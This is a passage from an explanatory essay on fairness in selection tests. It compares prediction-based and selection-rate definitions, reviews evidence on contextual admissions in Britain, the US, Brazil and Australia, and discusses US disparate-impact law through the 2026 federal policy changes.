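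If *g* is 14, the raw scores satisfy Cleary's rule even though the test lowers every disadvantaged applicant's score by 30 points. Any adjustment would then break the rule. The same thing happens with the unfair questions that Borsboom and colleagues use to argue against equal prediction, except that in their case the ability gap alone offsets the handicap.

In the SAT data, Culpepper and colleagues found an apparent handicap for Black students in mathematics, and found that the scores overpredicted these students' grades. The lines predicting grades from scores differed between groups more often in entering classes where the researchers also detected the mathematics handicap. Whatever lowers the mathematics scores may also lower grades, or both differences may be easier to detect in large classes.

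### What an institution has to measure

An institution can estimate the combined effect of *d*, *D* and *g* by comparing the later results of disadvantaged students and others with the same score, so it doesn't need to know each one separately. Evidence that background affects scores is not enough to estimate this effect. Universities UK's *Contextual Admissions* (2026), a guide for English universities, argues that circumstances beyond applicants' control, such as growing up in care, can push their results below what they are capable of. It cites 2025 A-level results, in which 49% of grades at independent schools were A or above, compared with 23% at academies, which are state schools. Such figures show the total gap, *D* + *d*, but not how much of it is *d*. If the total is 80 points, the reliability 0.8 and *g* zero, the difference in forecasts could be anywhere from −16, if the whole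 gap is in ability, to +64, if it is all handicap.

Universities UK also asks universities to compare the outcomes of students admitted through adjusted requirements with those of all other students. This comparison is useful for planning support, but it is too strict a test of prediction because many of the other students had far higher grades. A fairer test compares students who only just met the reduced requirement with students who only just met the standard one. If the two groups do equally well, the reduction is about right for prediction, and if the first group does worse, it is too large.

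Whether an adjustment improves prediction can change over time, because *g* depends partly on the institution. Aguinis and Culpepper list extra mentoring and tutoring for some groups among the likely causes of different prediction lines. If such help reduced *g* from 20 to 0, a forecast that was 6 points lower would become 14 points higher. Biased marking can make *g* look larger than it is, which can lead a university to reject an adjustment that accurate marks would support.

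In *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019), Blum and Stangl show that a fairness rule can make predictions more accurate when records are biased in this way. Suppose half of each group would succeed, but supervisors record half of group B's successes, chosen at random, as failures. A forecast based on these records gives members of group B half their real chance of success. But the recorded successes are a random sample of the real ones, so a cutoff selects about the same share of group B's recorded successes as of its real ones. An institution that selects the same share of recorded successes from each group, as in Cole's equal opportunity rule, can therefore recover the cutoffs that accurate records would have given.

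*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other kinds of data, provided that the most accurate selection rule already satisfies the fairness rule. This condition is demanding. In Cole's Case B, the common cutoff violates the equal opportunity rule even though the records are accurate, so imposing the rule there would not correct any error.

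### When one group's scores are noisier

The model so far applies when scores are equally reliable in both groups. If they are less reliable for disadvantaged applicants, the right adjustment depends on the score. Suppose the reliability is 0.7 for disadvantaged applicants and 0.8 for others. Let the others average 500, with *D* at 50, *d* at 30 and *g* at 0. At a score of 500, the disadvantaged applicant's forecast is 6 points higher than the other's. The forecasts are equal at 560, and at 700 the disadvantaged applicant's is 14 points lower. A fixed bonus would therefore be wrong at most scores, and a university with a cutoff of 600 would have no predictive reason to give one.

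Noise matters even when two groups have the same ability and the test has no average bias. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) compares three ways of selecting from such groups. In the following example, the groups are equal in size, their scores have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, and the institution selects 10% of all applicants.

| Method | Noisier group selected | Other group selected | Average ability of those selected (SDs above the mean) |
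|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw scores | 13.3% | 6.7% | 1.38 |
| Equal selection rates | 10% | 10% | 1.45 |
| Highest forecasts | 6.7% | 13.3% | 1.48 |

Large errors push more members of the noisier group to both the top and the bottom of the raw ranking. That group therefore has the higher selection rate when the institution selects fewer than half of all applicants, and the lower rate when it selects more than half. Emelianov and colleagues prove that in this setting, equal selection rates, which people usually defend on grounds of fairness, always yield a higher average ability than raw ranking, unless the institution selects exactly half, when the two methods coincide.

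Forecasts do better still because they shrink each score toward the average, and shrink less reliable scores more. But they require a member of the group with noisier scores to score 2.1 standard deviations of ability above the average, compared with 1.2 for the other group.

When applicants are ranked by raw score, those selected from the group with noisier scores have an average ability of 1.14, compared with 1.84 for those selected from the other group. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) derives the same pattern for any common cutoff above the average. Someone who saw only the later results might conclude that the institution had favored the noisier group, although it had treated every score alike.

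### Dropping the test

Some universities have dropped admissions tests instead of adjusting scores. In *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*, Garg, Li and Monachou (2020) model a university that knows how far each part of an application underrates each group and corrects for it. The university can remove this bias but not the random error. Dropping the test leaves it with less information, but lets people who could not take the test apply.

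Suppose two groups of applicants are equal in size and ability, and the university admits 10% of all applicants. Grades, essays and references together have a reliability of 0.5 for disadvantaged applicants, whose schools the university does not know well, and 0.8 for others. The test has a reliability of 0.8 for everyone, and its errors are independent of those in the other material.

| Policy | Disadvantaged group admitted | Other group admitted | Average ability of those admitted (SDs above the mean) |
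|---|---|---|---|
| Test required, everyone can take it | 9.6% | 10.4% | 1.63 |
| Test required, half the disadvantaged group can take it | 6.4% | 13.6% | 1.51 |
| No test | 7.4% | 12.6% | 1.42 |

In this example, dropping the test increases the disadvantaged group's share of places only if fewer than about 62% of the group can take it, and increases the average ability of those admitted only if fewer than about a quarter can. If half the group can take the test, dropping it increases the group's share but reduces average ability. If everyone can take it, dropping it reduces both.

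Garg and colleagues prove that such thresholds exist in general. They also prove that when there are no barriers to taking the test, dropping it always lowers the average ability of the students admitted from each group. In their simulations based on records from the University of Texas at Austin, dropping the test improved every measure in some settings and worsened them all in others.

Access to testing is a real problem. Hyman (2016) found that for every ten poor students who score well enough for college on the SAT or ACT, another five would do so but take neither test, so about two-thirds of such students take a test. At that level of access, dropping the test in the example would slightly reduce the disadvantaged group's admission rate. The barrier may differ between tests. After the University of California, Berkeley, stopped requiring the GRE, a test for graduate applicants, applications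 to its graduate programs rose by 19%, and doctoral applications from under-represented minorities rose by 42%.

Sirolly, Ma and Kanoria (2025), in *The Impact of Race-Blind and Test-Optional Admissions on Racial Diversity and Merit*, simulated what would happen if every American college made tests optional, using self-reported data from nearly 550,000 applicants from 2012 to 2020. They assumed that colleges treat anyone who withholds a score as having the average score for applicants with the same high school grades. This helps Black and Hispanic applicants, who score lower on average than others with the same grades. Their share of places at the more selective colleges rose by 5 to 10% of its previous level, and the average SAT score at the most selective ones fell by up to 10 points. The simulation assumed that applicants would still apply to the same colleges. It also measured merit by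 SAT scores, so it doesn't show whether the students admitted would have earned lower grades in college.

### Individual, school and area measures

An adjustment can improve prediction only if it goes to applicants who are disadvantaged. Universities in Britain often identify disadvantage by postcode, using POLAR, an official measure that ranks areas by how many young people enter higher education. Gorard and colleagues report that only 10% of students from the lowest-ranked fifth of areas had been eligible for free school meals at 15, and only 12% of all students who had been eligible came from those areas.

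Suppose 100 applicants have been eligible for free meals, and their forecasts should be 14 points higher than their raw scores suggest. On these percentages, 12 of them live in the low-ranked areas, along with 108 applicants who have not been eligible. If a university gives everyone from these areas the 17.5-point bonus, which raises each forecast by 14 points, it corrects 12 forecasts, makes 108 others 14 points too high and leaves 88 others 14 points too low. That makes 196 wrong forecasts, compared with 100 without the bonus. The full bonus reduces the number of wrong forecasts only if more than half the people who receive it are disadvantaged. When 10% are disadvantaged, as in this example, the bonus that best fits everyone in the area is less than 2 points.

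This calculation treats free school meals as a perfect measure of disadvantage, but they miss pupils at independent schools and eligible families who did not claim. Universities UK notes these gaps but still rates the measure as highly reliable. It considers school data moderately reliable, and area data useful only alongside other information. But the best measure depends on what causes the handicap. If poor teaching lowers everyone's grades at a school, information about the school identifies the handicap directly, whereas family income misses the better-off pupils there. Even then, a school's average results measure the handicap imprecisely, because they also reflect its pupils' ability and vary from year to year.

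Using several measures together reduces misclassification but risks counting the same handicap twice. If a university gives 17.5 points for free school meals and another 17.5 for a weak school, and both measures reflect the same 30-point handicap, it will overestimate the applicant by 14 points. It can avoid this by estimating all the measures' effects in one equation. Universities UK warns about a related mistake, reducing an offer for a reason the exam board has already taken into account. If the board has restored the full 30 points, *d* is zero, and the forecast for a disadvantaged applicant is already 10 points lower than for others with the same score, even if *g* is also zero.

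## What has happened where universities took background into account?

Universities that take applicants' backgrounds into account change either the score, the entry requirement, or the information available to the person reading the application. The University of Campinas (Unicamp) in Brazil has added points to exam scores. Many British universities lower the grades they ask for. American colleges have mostly relied on their readers' judgment, often with data about each applicant's school and neighborhood.

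If disadvantaged applicants have the lower selection rate, giving them a bonus or a lower entry requirement moves selection rates toward equality. A lower entry requirement leaves the scores unchanged, but a bonus changes what they predict. The bonus moves the scores toward equal prediction only if the raw scores underpredict disadvantaged applicants' results.

An admissions reader who uses background information to forecast results more accurately moves toward Cleary's rule, while one who uses it to reward achievement in difficult circumstances moves toward equal selection rates. These aims can conflict, because a low average at an applicant's school can lower the forecast for a given score.

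### Three comparisons

Whether a policy seems to have worked depends heavily on whom researchers compare its students with. Suppose a university normally asks for AAA at A-level but makes disadvantaged applicants a *contextual offer*, one adjusted for background, of ABB. Of the disadvantaged students admitted with ABB, 70% earn a good degree. The university's other students have a 90% chance on average, because two-thirds have A\*A\*A\* and a 95% chance, and one-third have AAA and an 80% chance. More advantaged students admitted with ABB in the past had a 65% chance.

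| Contextual entrants (70%) compared with | Their success rate | Difference | Claim that the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| all other entrants | 90% | −20 points | selected students succeed equally often in every group |
| other students with the same grades | 65% | +5 points | the same grades predict the same results |
| the applicants they displaced | 80% | −10 points | the adjustment costs the university no successes |

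The 20-point gap reflects the other entrants' higher grades. Disadvantaged students with ABB do 5 points better here than their grades predict, so more accurate prediction would justify lowering their grade requirement somewhat. But a two-grade difference corresponds to 15 points, or 7.5 per grade. Lowering the requirement by two-thirds of a grade would give applicants at the two cutoffs the same chance of success. Lowering it by two full grades results in one fewer successful student for every ten places the university fills this way.

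The comparison with all other entrants is the most common because researchers can make it using a university's ordinary records. Comparing students with the same grades requires enough overlap in grades between the groups. The displaced applicants are the hardest to study because they went elsewhere. None of the three comparisons tests Thorndike's or Cole's rule, because doing so would also require estimating how many rejected applicants would have succeeded.

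### Lower offers in Britain

Universities usually reduce their entry requirements by one or two grades to account for an applicant's background, according to a July 2026 guide from Universities UK. The guide applies to English universities that have signed up to a code on fair admissions. A university that reduces its requirements further has a greater duty to support the students it admits. It should also not lower an offer again when exam results arrive.

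The Sutton Trust's *Evidence review on university contextual admissions*, which the education charity prepared for the same project, counts the measures of disadvantage that 55 universities use. Time in care is the most common, at 49 universities. Free school meals and POLAR, the area measure, are tied at 35, although POLAR misclassifies far more people. The median university uses seven measures, and 16 universities require applicants to meet more than one, so two applicants with similar backgrounds can be treated differently. Nottingham partly allows for how reliable each measure is, usually lowering its offer by one grade for applicants who qualify through their area and by two for those who have received free school meals.

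Lower offers on this scale are recent. Until a few years ago, many selective universities considered an applicant's background but would not reduce the grades they required. In 2018 the Office for Students, England's university regulator, called on the most selective universities to admit more students from areas where few young people go to university. All 25 then committed to using background information, and 19 planned to start, continue or extend lower entry requirements for disadvantaged applicants.

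The most detailed study of the outcomes, *Evaluating Contextual Offer Making at Durham University* (Boliver and Jones, 2025), examined the records of 11,392 British students who entered between 2018 and 2020. Durham's standard offers range from AAB to A\*A\*A, and more than a third of its undergraduates come from private schools. About a fifth of the students in the study had received a contextual offer. Most of these were general contextual offers. Durham now makes these to applicants who meet at least two of six criteria, such as living in a low-participation area, attending a state school or receiving free school meals. The other contextual offers went to students who had completed an outreach program.

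The share of Durham's entrants with a contextual offer rose from 17.2% in 2018 to 26.6% in 2020. Over the same period, the share from the two-fifths of areas with the lowest participation in higher education, a measure the regulator monitored, rose from 15.4% to 22.3%. On a measure of local deprivation that Durham did not use in making offers, the share from the most deprived two-fifths of areas rose less, from 16.3% to 19.5%. The share from state schools fell from 60.7% to 57.9%. Most of the growth came in 2020, when teachers' assessments replaced exams, so contextual offers may not account for all of it.

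Some students who received a contextual offer didn't need it, because their grades met the standard offer. Among those with A-levels, 45% of students with general contextual offers and 59% of those from outreach programs got grades below the standard offer. Some of these students might have got in anyway, because Durham also admitted 1,338 students who had missed a standard offer. Those 1,338 students are a useful comparison group because they all had lower grades than their course normally required, but few came from disadvantaged areas.

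| | General contextual offer | Contextual offer after outreach | Missed standard offer | Met standard offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 2,012 | 399 | 1,338 | 7,643 |
| A-levels below standard offer | 45% | 59% | 100% | 0% |
| Passed year 1 | 93.2% | 96.2% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Passed year 2 | 92.2% | 95.3% | 96.7% | 97.0% |
| Passed year 3 | 89.6% | 90.7% | 92.3% | 91.3% |
| Average mark, year 1 | 60.3 | 62.3 | 62.4 | 64.8 |
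| Average mark, year 2 | 59.7 | 62.7 | 62.5 | 65.8 |
| Average mark, year 3 | 59.0 | 61.0 | 61.2 | 63.0 |
| First-class degree | 28.8% | 34.2% | 31.6% | 51.3% |
| First or upper-second-class degree | 83.2% | 90.0% | 89.1% | 93.7% |

The pass mark is 40, and a mark of 60 usually earns an upper second, the second-highest class of degree. The pass rates for years 2 and 3 cover only students who had passed the year before, so small annual gaps add up. Multiplying the three rates suggests that about 77% of students with general contextual offers passed every year, compared with 85% of those who had met a standard offer. The gap is largest for first-class degrees and hardly changes when Boliver and Jones adjust for sex, ethnicity, year of entry and degree course.

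Boliver and Jones call the policy a success because most contextual entrants do well in absolute terms. That is reasonable if the question is whether Durham set its minimum too low, since even students who entered two or more grades below the standard offer averaged marks of around 60. But the results do not support the argument that disadvantaged applicants' grades understate how well they will do at Durham. Contextual entrants earned slightly lower marks than other students with similar A-level grades relative to their course's requirement, and this was true at almost every grade level.

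The table supports the same conclusion. More than half of the students with general contextual offers had reached the standard grades, while none of those who had missed a standard offer had. Yet the students who had missed a standard offer averaged 2 to 3 marks more in every year. When Boliver and Jones adjust for course and personal characteristics, the third-year difference disappears, but the contextual entrants still had better grades when they arrived. A common prediction line would therefore overpredict the contextual entrants' marks. Students from the outreach programs did about as well as those who had missed a standard offer, possibly because the programs prepared them or selected the most determined applicants.

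In the Sutton Trust's review, results vary considerably between universities. At Bristol, 90.9% of contextual offer holders have earned a first or upper second since 2018, compared with 91.1% of standard offer holders. At Strathclyde, contextual entrants had a 62.2% chance of completing their degree, compared with 77.4% for others. The Sutton Trust concludes that contextual admissions can widen access without lowering academic standards. Bristol's figures fit that conclusion better than Strathclyde's, but both compare contextual entrants with all other entrants, so neither shows whether grades predict equally well for both groups.

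A study of accounting and finance at Birmingham did compare students with equivalent entry qualifications. Those who had passed the university's outreach program did better in every year than those who had not taken part. As at Durham, this is better evidence about people who complete such a program than about disadvantaged applicants in general. National figures could settle some of these questions, but the main datasets do not record who received a contextual offer.

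Contextual offers also influence where applicants choose to study. At the London School of Economics, 68.5% of people with a contextual offer made it their first choice, compared with 63.9% of those with a standard offer. Universities could therefore use lower offers to attract students as well as to assess them fairly. In 2019 Durham gave a two-grade reduction only to applicants who made it their first choice, but it dropped this condition the next year. Universities UK's guide now rules out using contextual offers to secure acceptances.

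None of the British evaluations in the review follows the applicants who lost a place. Boliver and Jones cite Black, Denning and Rothstein's study of Texas, which guarantees places at its public universities to students near the top of every high school. Disadvantaged students who gained access to selective colleges became more likely to enroll in college and graduate. Students who lost access were no less likely to do so, because they generally went to other colleges. This suggests that the displaced applicants suffered less than one might fear, but it does not show whether fewer students succeeded at the selective colleges as a result.

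### The "adversity score" and Landscape

In the United States, the College Board tried to give admissions officers better information without changing anyone's score. Its Environmental Context Dashboard showed an applicant's SAT score beside the range of scores at their high school. It also rated the school and neighborhood from 1 to 100, based on factors such as income, crime, housing and education, and averaged the two ratings into an "Overall Adversity Index".

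The index caused a public outcry in 2019. Many people thought the College Board was adjusting SAT scores, which it never did, or that the number rated students rather than their surroundings. In August the College Board replaced the dashboard with Landscape, which reported on the school and neighborhood separately and avoided words such as "adversity". David Coleman, the board's chief executive, said the "idea of a single score was wrong", according to Times Higher Education's *US admissions service backtracks student adversity score*.

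Early experiments suggested that information about an applicant's background could make a large difference to admissions decisions. *Increasing Admission of Low-Income Students in Engineering*, by Bastedo, Bowman and colleagues, describes an experiment in which admissions officers were 13 percentage points more likely to admit a low-income engineering applicant when they had fuller data on the high school, though the applications were invented.

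*Admitting Students in Context* (Bastedo, Bell and colleagues, 2022) tested the dashboard on real applications. Admissions officers at eight universities re-read about 18,000 applications from earlier years, mostly from borderline applicants. A random selection came with the dashboard. On average, seeing it did not make officers any more favorable to applicants from difficult surroundings.

The dashboard did matter for applicants from unfamiliar high schools. With it, an applicant's chance of admission rose by about 2 percentage points for every 100 SAT points by which they outscored their school's stronger students, whereas without it the chance barely rose. There is also weak evidence that the index helped applicants from difficult surroundings at universities that relied less on formulas.

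A larger change appeared even in applications without the dashboard, where officers could not see the index. Each extra point on the index went with a 1.1% rise in the odds of admission, compared with 0.6% in the universities' real decisions. Bastedo and colleagues think the briefing before the experiment prompted officers to look for signs of disadvantage in essays, references and school profiles. Officers may also have been more generous because, in the experiment, they did not have to find money for financial aid or worry about whether anyone would graduate.

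Evidence from real decisions is more encouraging, but it comes from a simple before-and-after comparison. Brookings' *Can better information on applicants’ backgrounds increase socioeconomic diversity at selective colleges?* describes a study of 43 colleges and more than 3.7 million applicants. In the colleges' first year with Landscape, applicants from the most challenging backgrounds had about a 25% chance of admission, compared with about 20% for similar applicants the year before. Their chance of enrolling did not change overall, but it rose by 4 to 10 points at nine colleges, most of which used Landscape to help award scholarships. Everyone who worked on the study was a current or former College Board employee, and other changes at the colleges could have contributed to the result.

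These studies track students only up to admission or enrollment, so they cannot show whether the additional students did as well as others with the same scores. A separate study, reported by Inside Higher Ed (2023), found that considering grades and scores in light of an applicant's resources can identify disadvantaged students who are very likely to succeed. That is a reason to admit them, but it doesn't show that their scores underpredict their performance.

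In September 2025 the College Board announced that it would discontinue Landscape. Its announcement, *An Update on Landscape*, attributes the decision to changing federal and state policy on how colleges use demographic and geographic information, and does not suggest that the tool had failed. It also notes that Landscape never used data on race.

### Reading scores in context at Dartmouth

Colleges can consider applicants' backgrounds when reading their test scores without adjusting the scores, and Dartmouth is an example of how much difference this can make. *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants* (Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine, 2025) studies people who applied to Dartmouth in 2017 and 2018, when it required test scores, and in 2021 and 2022, when it did not. The paper classes applicants as "less advantaged" if they would be the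 first in their family to attend college, went to a high school among the most disadvantaged fifth in America, or live in a neighborhood with below-median income.

At Dartmouth, SAT scores explained 22% of the variation in first-year grades, and high school grades explained 9%. The relation between scores and college grades was similar for more and less advantaged students, and no disadvantaged group did better than its scores predicted. Under Cleary's rule, Dartmouth would have no reason to treat applicants with equal scores differently. Yet when it required scores, it admitted 8.0% of less advantaged applicants who scored between 1400 and 1440, compared with 3.8% of other applicants in that range.

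As a result, applicants from neighborhoods of all income levels had similar chances of admission, even though those from richer neighborhoods scored higher on average. If Dartmouth had judged everyone by the standard it applied to applicants from the richest tenth of neighborhoods, the chance of admission would have risen steeply with neighborhood income. Dartmouth thus had both roughly equal prediction and roughly equal selection rates, but gave up the single cutoff. Sacerdote and colleagues recognize that such a college is not simply trying to maximize first-year grades. They suggest that it may value high scores achieved despite obstacles, or want to increase social mobility.

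Applicants largely could not see that universities read scores in light of background. When Dartmouth made tests optional, 46% of applicants withheld their scores. Applicants could look up the scores of enrolled students, whose median was 1520, and many with a 1400 concluded that theirs was too low. Less advantaged applicants with such scores withheld them about as often as others did, although a 1400 could strengthen their applications.

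To estimate the harm, Sacerdote and colleagues used about 5,000 scores that applicants had sent to Dartmouth and later asked it not to consider. Admissions officers did not see these scores, but the researchers could. Among less advantaged applicants who scored at least 1420, 10.2% of those who reported their score got in, compared with 2.9% of those who withheld it. For applicants who would be the first in their family to attend college, the figures were 10.0% and 4.3%. More advantaged applicants gained less from reporting, probably because officers already knew their high schools and could judge their grades without a score.

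Applicants chose whether to report their scores, so part of the difference may reflect other strengths, such as excellent references, that may have made them more confident about sending a score. The estimate also assumes that the scores the researchers could see were typical of all withheld scores. Even so, reporting made the most difference for applicants from little-known schools, which fits the explanation that officers lacked information about them. The dashboard experiment found a similar pattern.

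Dropping the test requirement appears to have helped some disadvantaged applicants. *Test-Optional College Admissions* found that after tests became optional, elite colleges enrolled more students with low scores and high grades, particularly first-generation and lower-income students. Sacerdote and colleagues also suspect that low-scoring disadvantaged applicants benefited at Dartmouth. A test-optional rule can therefore raise a group's selection rate while lowering the chances of its highest scorers, who are the most likely to do well under equal prediction.

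### Points added to scores

Unicamp's bonus is the most direct form of adjustment. Better-off Brazilian families often pay for private schools, and their children have taken many of the places at the best public universities. Research on Unicamp's students had found that those from public schools did better, relative to their entrance results, than those from private schools. So from 2005 Unicamp added 30 points to the exam scores of applicants from public high schools. According to Brazzil's *Brazilian University Gives Blacks Extra Points on Entrance Exam*, the university also added 10 points for Black, mixed-race and Indigenous applicants, and the number of public-school graduates in the entering class rose by 22% in the first year.

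In *Redistribution without distortion*, Estevan, Gall and Morin (2017) confirm that the bonus significantly raised public-school applicants' chances of admission. They find little sign that applicants prepared less for the exam because they expected extra points, or more because competition had increased.

Early results suggested that the policy had not lowered academic standards, but Unicamp later made the bonus much larger. By 2016 public-school applicants received 60 points in the first phase of the exam and 90 in the second, and in 2017 they won 52% of the places, according to Unicamp's *Entrance exam* (2017). If scores have a standard deviation of 100, 30 points lift an applicant from the 50th percentile to the 62nd, and 90 points to the 82nd. Evidence that public-school students outperformed their entrance results could justify a 30-point bonus on predictive grounds without justifying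 a 90-point one. By 2026 Unicamp also had quotas for Black, mixed-race and Indigenous students and several other entry routes (Unicamp, 2026), so the bonus alone no longer explains who gets in.

Most school leavers apply to Australian universities with an Australian Tertiary Admission Rank (ATAR), which runs up to 99.95 and shows roughly what percentage of their age group they have outperformed. Universities can add points to this rank, called *adjustment factors*, for circumstances such as low family income, a disadvantaged school or a home far from a city, and then select on the total.

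On a percentile scale, the same number of points represents a much larger difference in achievement near the top than in the middle. If achievement follows a bell curve, moving an applicant from 50 to 55 is equivalent to a gain of 0.13 standard deviations, while moving one from 94 to 99 is equivalent to 0.77. If a disadvantage lowers the achievement of everyone it affects by the same amount, a 5-point adjustment that is right for an average applicant is about six times too large for someone applying to a course that requires 99.

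## Which adjustments does the law allow?

American and British law both treat adjustments for race differently from adjustments for poverty. A British university may lower its grade requirement for applicants who received free school meals. An American employer that lowered its cutoff for Black applicants would break federal law, even if this made its predictions more accurate. Neither country has written a single definition of fairness into its statutes.

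### Unequal selection rates as a warning sign

Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, an employer whose test disproportionately excludes Black applicants has to show that the test is related to job performance, whatever the employer intended. Lawyers call a test's unequal effect on different groups *disparate impact*. The Court requires the test to be valid, meaning that it predicts performance, but does not require it to predict equally well for every group.

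The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), issued by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies, explain how the agencies would apply this principle. They contain the four-fifths rule, which checks whether each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. Suppose an employer hires 60 of 200 white applicants (30%) and 18 of 100 Black applicants (18%). The Black applicants' rate is 60% of the white applicants' rate, which is below the threshold. The employer would have had to hire 24 of the Black applicants to meet the rule.

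With few applicants, the ratio can depend on a single decision. If an employer hires 5 of 10 white applicants and 1 of 5 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.4, and one more Black hire would raise it to 0.8. The Guidelines therefore allow for differences that rest on small numbers and are not statistically significant.

An employer that uses a fairness definition other than equal selection rates can easily fail the rule, as the ratios for Cole's Case B show.

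| What the employer makes equal | Minority selected | Majority selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate among the selected | 3.0% | 24.3% | 0.12 |
| Prediction (Cleary) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.19 |
| Selection rate ÷ base rate (Thorndike) | 13.3% | 21.6% | 0.62 |
| Selection rate among the capable (Cole) | 16.4% | 20.9% | 0.78 |
| Selection rate | 20% | 20% | 1.00 |

Failing the rule is not in itself illegal. The employer can justify the test with a validity study, which generally has to show a statistically significant relation between scores and performance. With 100 workers, a correlation of about 0.2 meets that standard. The Guidelines set no minimum correlation, but they call for closer review of a test that has a large adverse impact and whose scores are only weakly related to performance.

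The employer should also look for alternatives. The official *Questions & Answers* on the Guidelines describe a test under which Black applicants are selected at half the rate of white applicants. If another test raises the ratio to two-thirds and is about as valid, the employer should use it. In effect, the employer should prefer more equal selection rates when almost no validity is lost. In the earlier example of a cognitive test and an interview, giving the test less weight raised the ratio from about 0.4 to 0.55 but lowered validity from 0.48 to 0.46. Whether the reweighted combination is still "substantially" as valid is a matter of judgment.

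Equal final selection rates do not always protect an employer. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black and 80% of white candidates for promotion passed a written test. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that these promotion rates did not defeat a discrimination claim by Black candidates who had failed the test, because the law protects individuals as well as groups.

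### The Guidelines' own definition of unfairness

The EEOC's Guidelines also define test unfairness, and their definition is closer to Cleary's. A test may be unfair if one group typically scores lower and the difference in scores is not reflected in job performance. Cole's Case A fits this description exactly, because the minority scores one standard deviation lower and performs just as well. Case B is less clear, because the minority performs worse, but only by half a standard deviation. Cleary would find no unfairness in Case B, since the groups share a prediction line, but Thorndike would object that the groups differ less in performance than in scores.

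In a later passage, the agencies call unfairness "demonstrated" when a group performs better or worse than its scores indicate, compared with other groups, which is Cleary's rule. But the remedy follows a different standard. The employer may replace the test, or keep it and change how it uses the scores so that the chance of being selected is compatible with the chance of succeeding in the job. This resembles Guion's principle that people with equal chances of success should have equal chances of being hired, if applied to individuals, or Thorndike's constant ratio rule, if applied to groups. The agencies did not choose between these readings and described fairness as "a developing concept".

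### The 1991 ban and the firefighters' exams

Under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, employers can be sued over unequal selection rates, but they may not use the most direct way of equalizing them. The Act wrote disparate impact into statute, so an employer whose test has this effect must show that the test is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". It also forbids employers to adjust test scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter test results because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. This ban ended the within-group scoring of the General Aptitude Test Battery.

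The ban also covers adjustments that would make predictions more accurate. In Case A, adding one point to every minority score would give both groups the same prediction line, the same distribution of scores and the same selection rate. This adjustment would satisfy every definition in the table above, but employers still may not make it. The ban also rules out most ways of keeping an unfair test but using its scores differently, an option the Guidelines suggest, so in practice an employer has to find a better test.

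Courts have allowed an exception for physical fitness. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the FBI could require 30 push-ups of male trainees and 14 of female trainees if the two standards were equally demanding. The reasoning depends on physiological differences between the sexes, so it gives little support for using different standards on tests of knowledge or mental ability.

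*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) arose after New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters two promotion exams, saw unequal results, and tried to avoid a lawsuit.

| Exam | White candidates who passed | Black candidates who passed | Hispanic candidates who passed | Lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | 25 of 43 (58%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 15 (20%) | 0.34 |
| Captain | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 0.59 |

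Both exams clearly failed the four-fifths rule, and the city discarded the results. Firefighters who had done well sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four. It held that an employer may take such a step because of race only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" for believing that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Besides the gap in pass rates, the city needed strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact.

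Employers can therefore use some of the methods that bring selection rates closer together only before a test is given. The Court accepted that an employer may consider how to design a test that gives everyone a fair opportunity. But it warned that the city could violate the 1991 ban if, after seeing the results, it changed the weights of the written and oral parts or grouped scores into bands to help minority candidates.

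### Federal policy since April 2025

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel later concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (9 June 2026) that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. The department linked this opinion to the order, as Clark Hill's *DOJ Opinion on EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines* (2026) notes.

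The lawyers argue that almost every hiring requirement affects some groups more than others, so employers who fear lawsuits will make decisions by race to keep selection rates equal. They also argue that because the government may not discriminate by race, it may not pressure employers into doing so. They would keep disparate impact only as a way to expose probable intentional discrimination. An employer would need only a rational business reason for its test, and courts would presume that aptitude tests and SAT scores are job-related.

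The lawyers are right that unequal selection rates are a poor sign of discrimination. When base rates differ, even a test that predicts equally well for each group produces unequal selection rates at some cutoffs. But the Guidelines already let an employer defend unequal rates with evidence that its test predicts performance. Under the new reading, an employer could use a test without such evidence, as long as the test had a plausible connection to the job. The agencies had rejected that standard in the *Questions & Answers*, which state that a merely rational relationship between test and job does not satisfy Title VII.

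The opinion is also hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, because the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent and Duke Power still lost. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that *Griggs* involved at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination. It bases its general approach on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. *Callais* was about electoral districts, and the Office itself extended its reasoning to hiring tests.

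*A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) defends the older approach. Burrows, a former EEOC chair, argues that the central question about any screening method, including software that scores résumés, is whether it measures what the job requires.

Federal agencies have started to follow the opinion. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, removed the Guidelines from its regulations but still requires job-related selection methods. The change took effect on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines, but National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes this plan as a statement of intent, not a change in the law. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that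 the agency has submitted a proposal for White House review that would rescind decades-old hiring guidelines, apparently these.

The EEOC has withdrawn its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. The withdrawal does not overturn two Supreme Court decisions that allowed some voluntary plans (J. J. Keller, *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans*, 2026).

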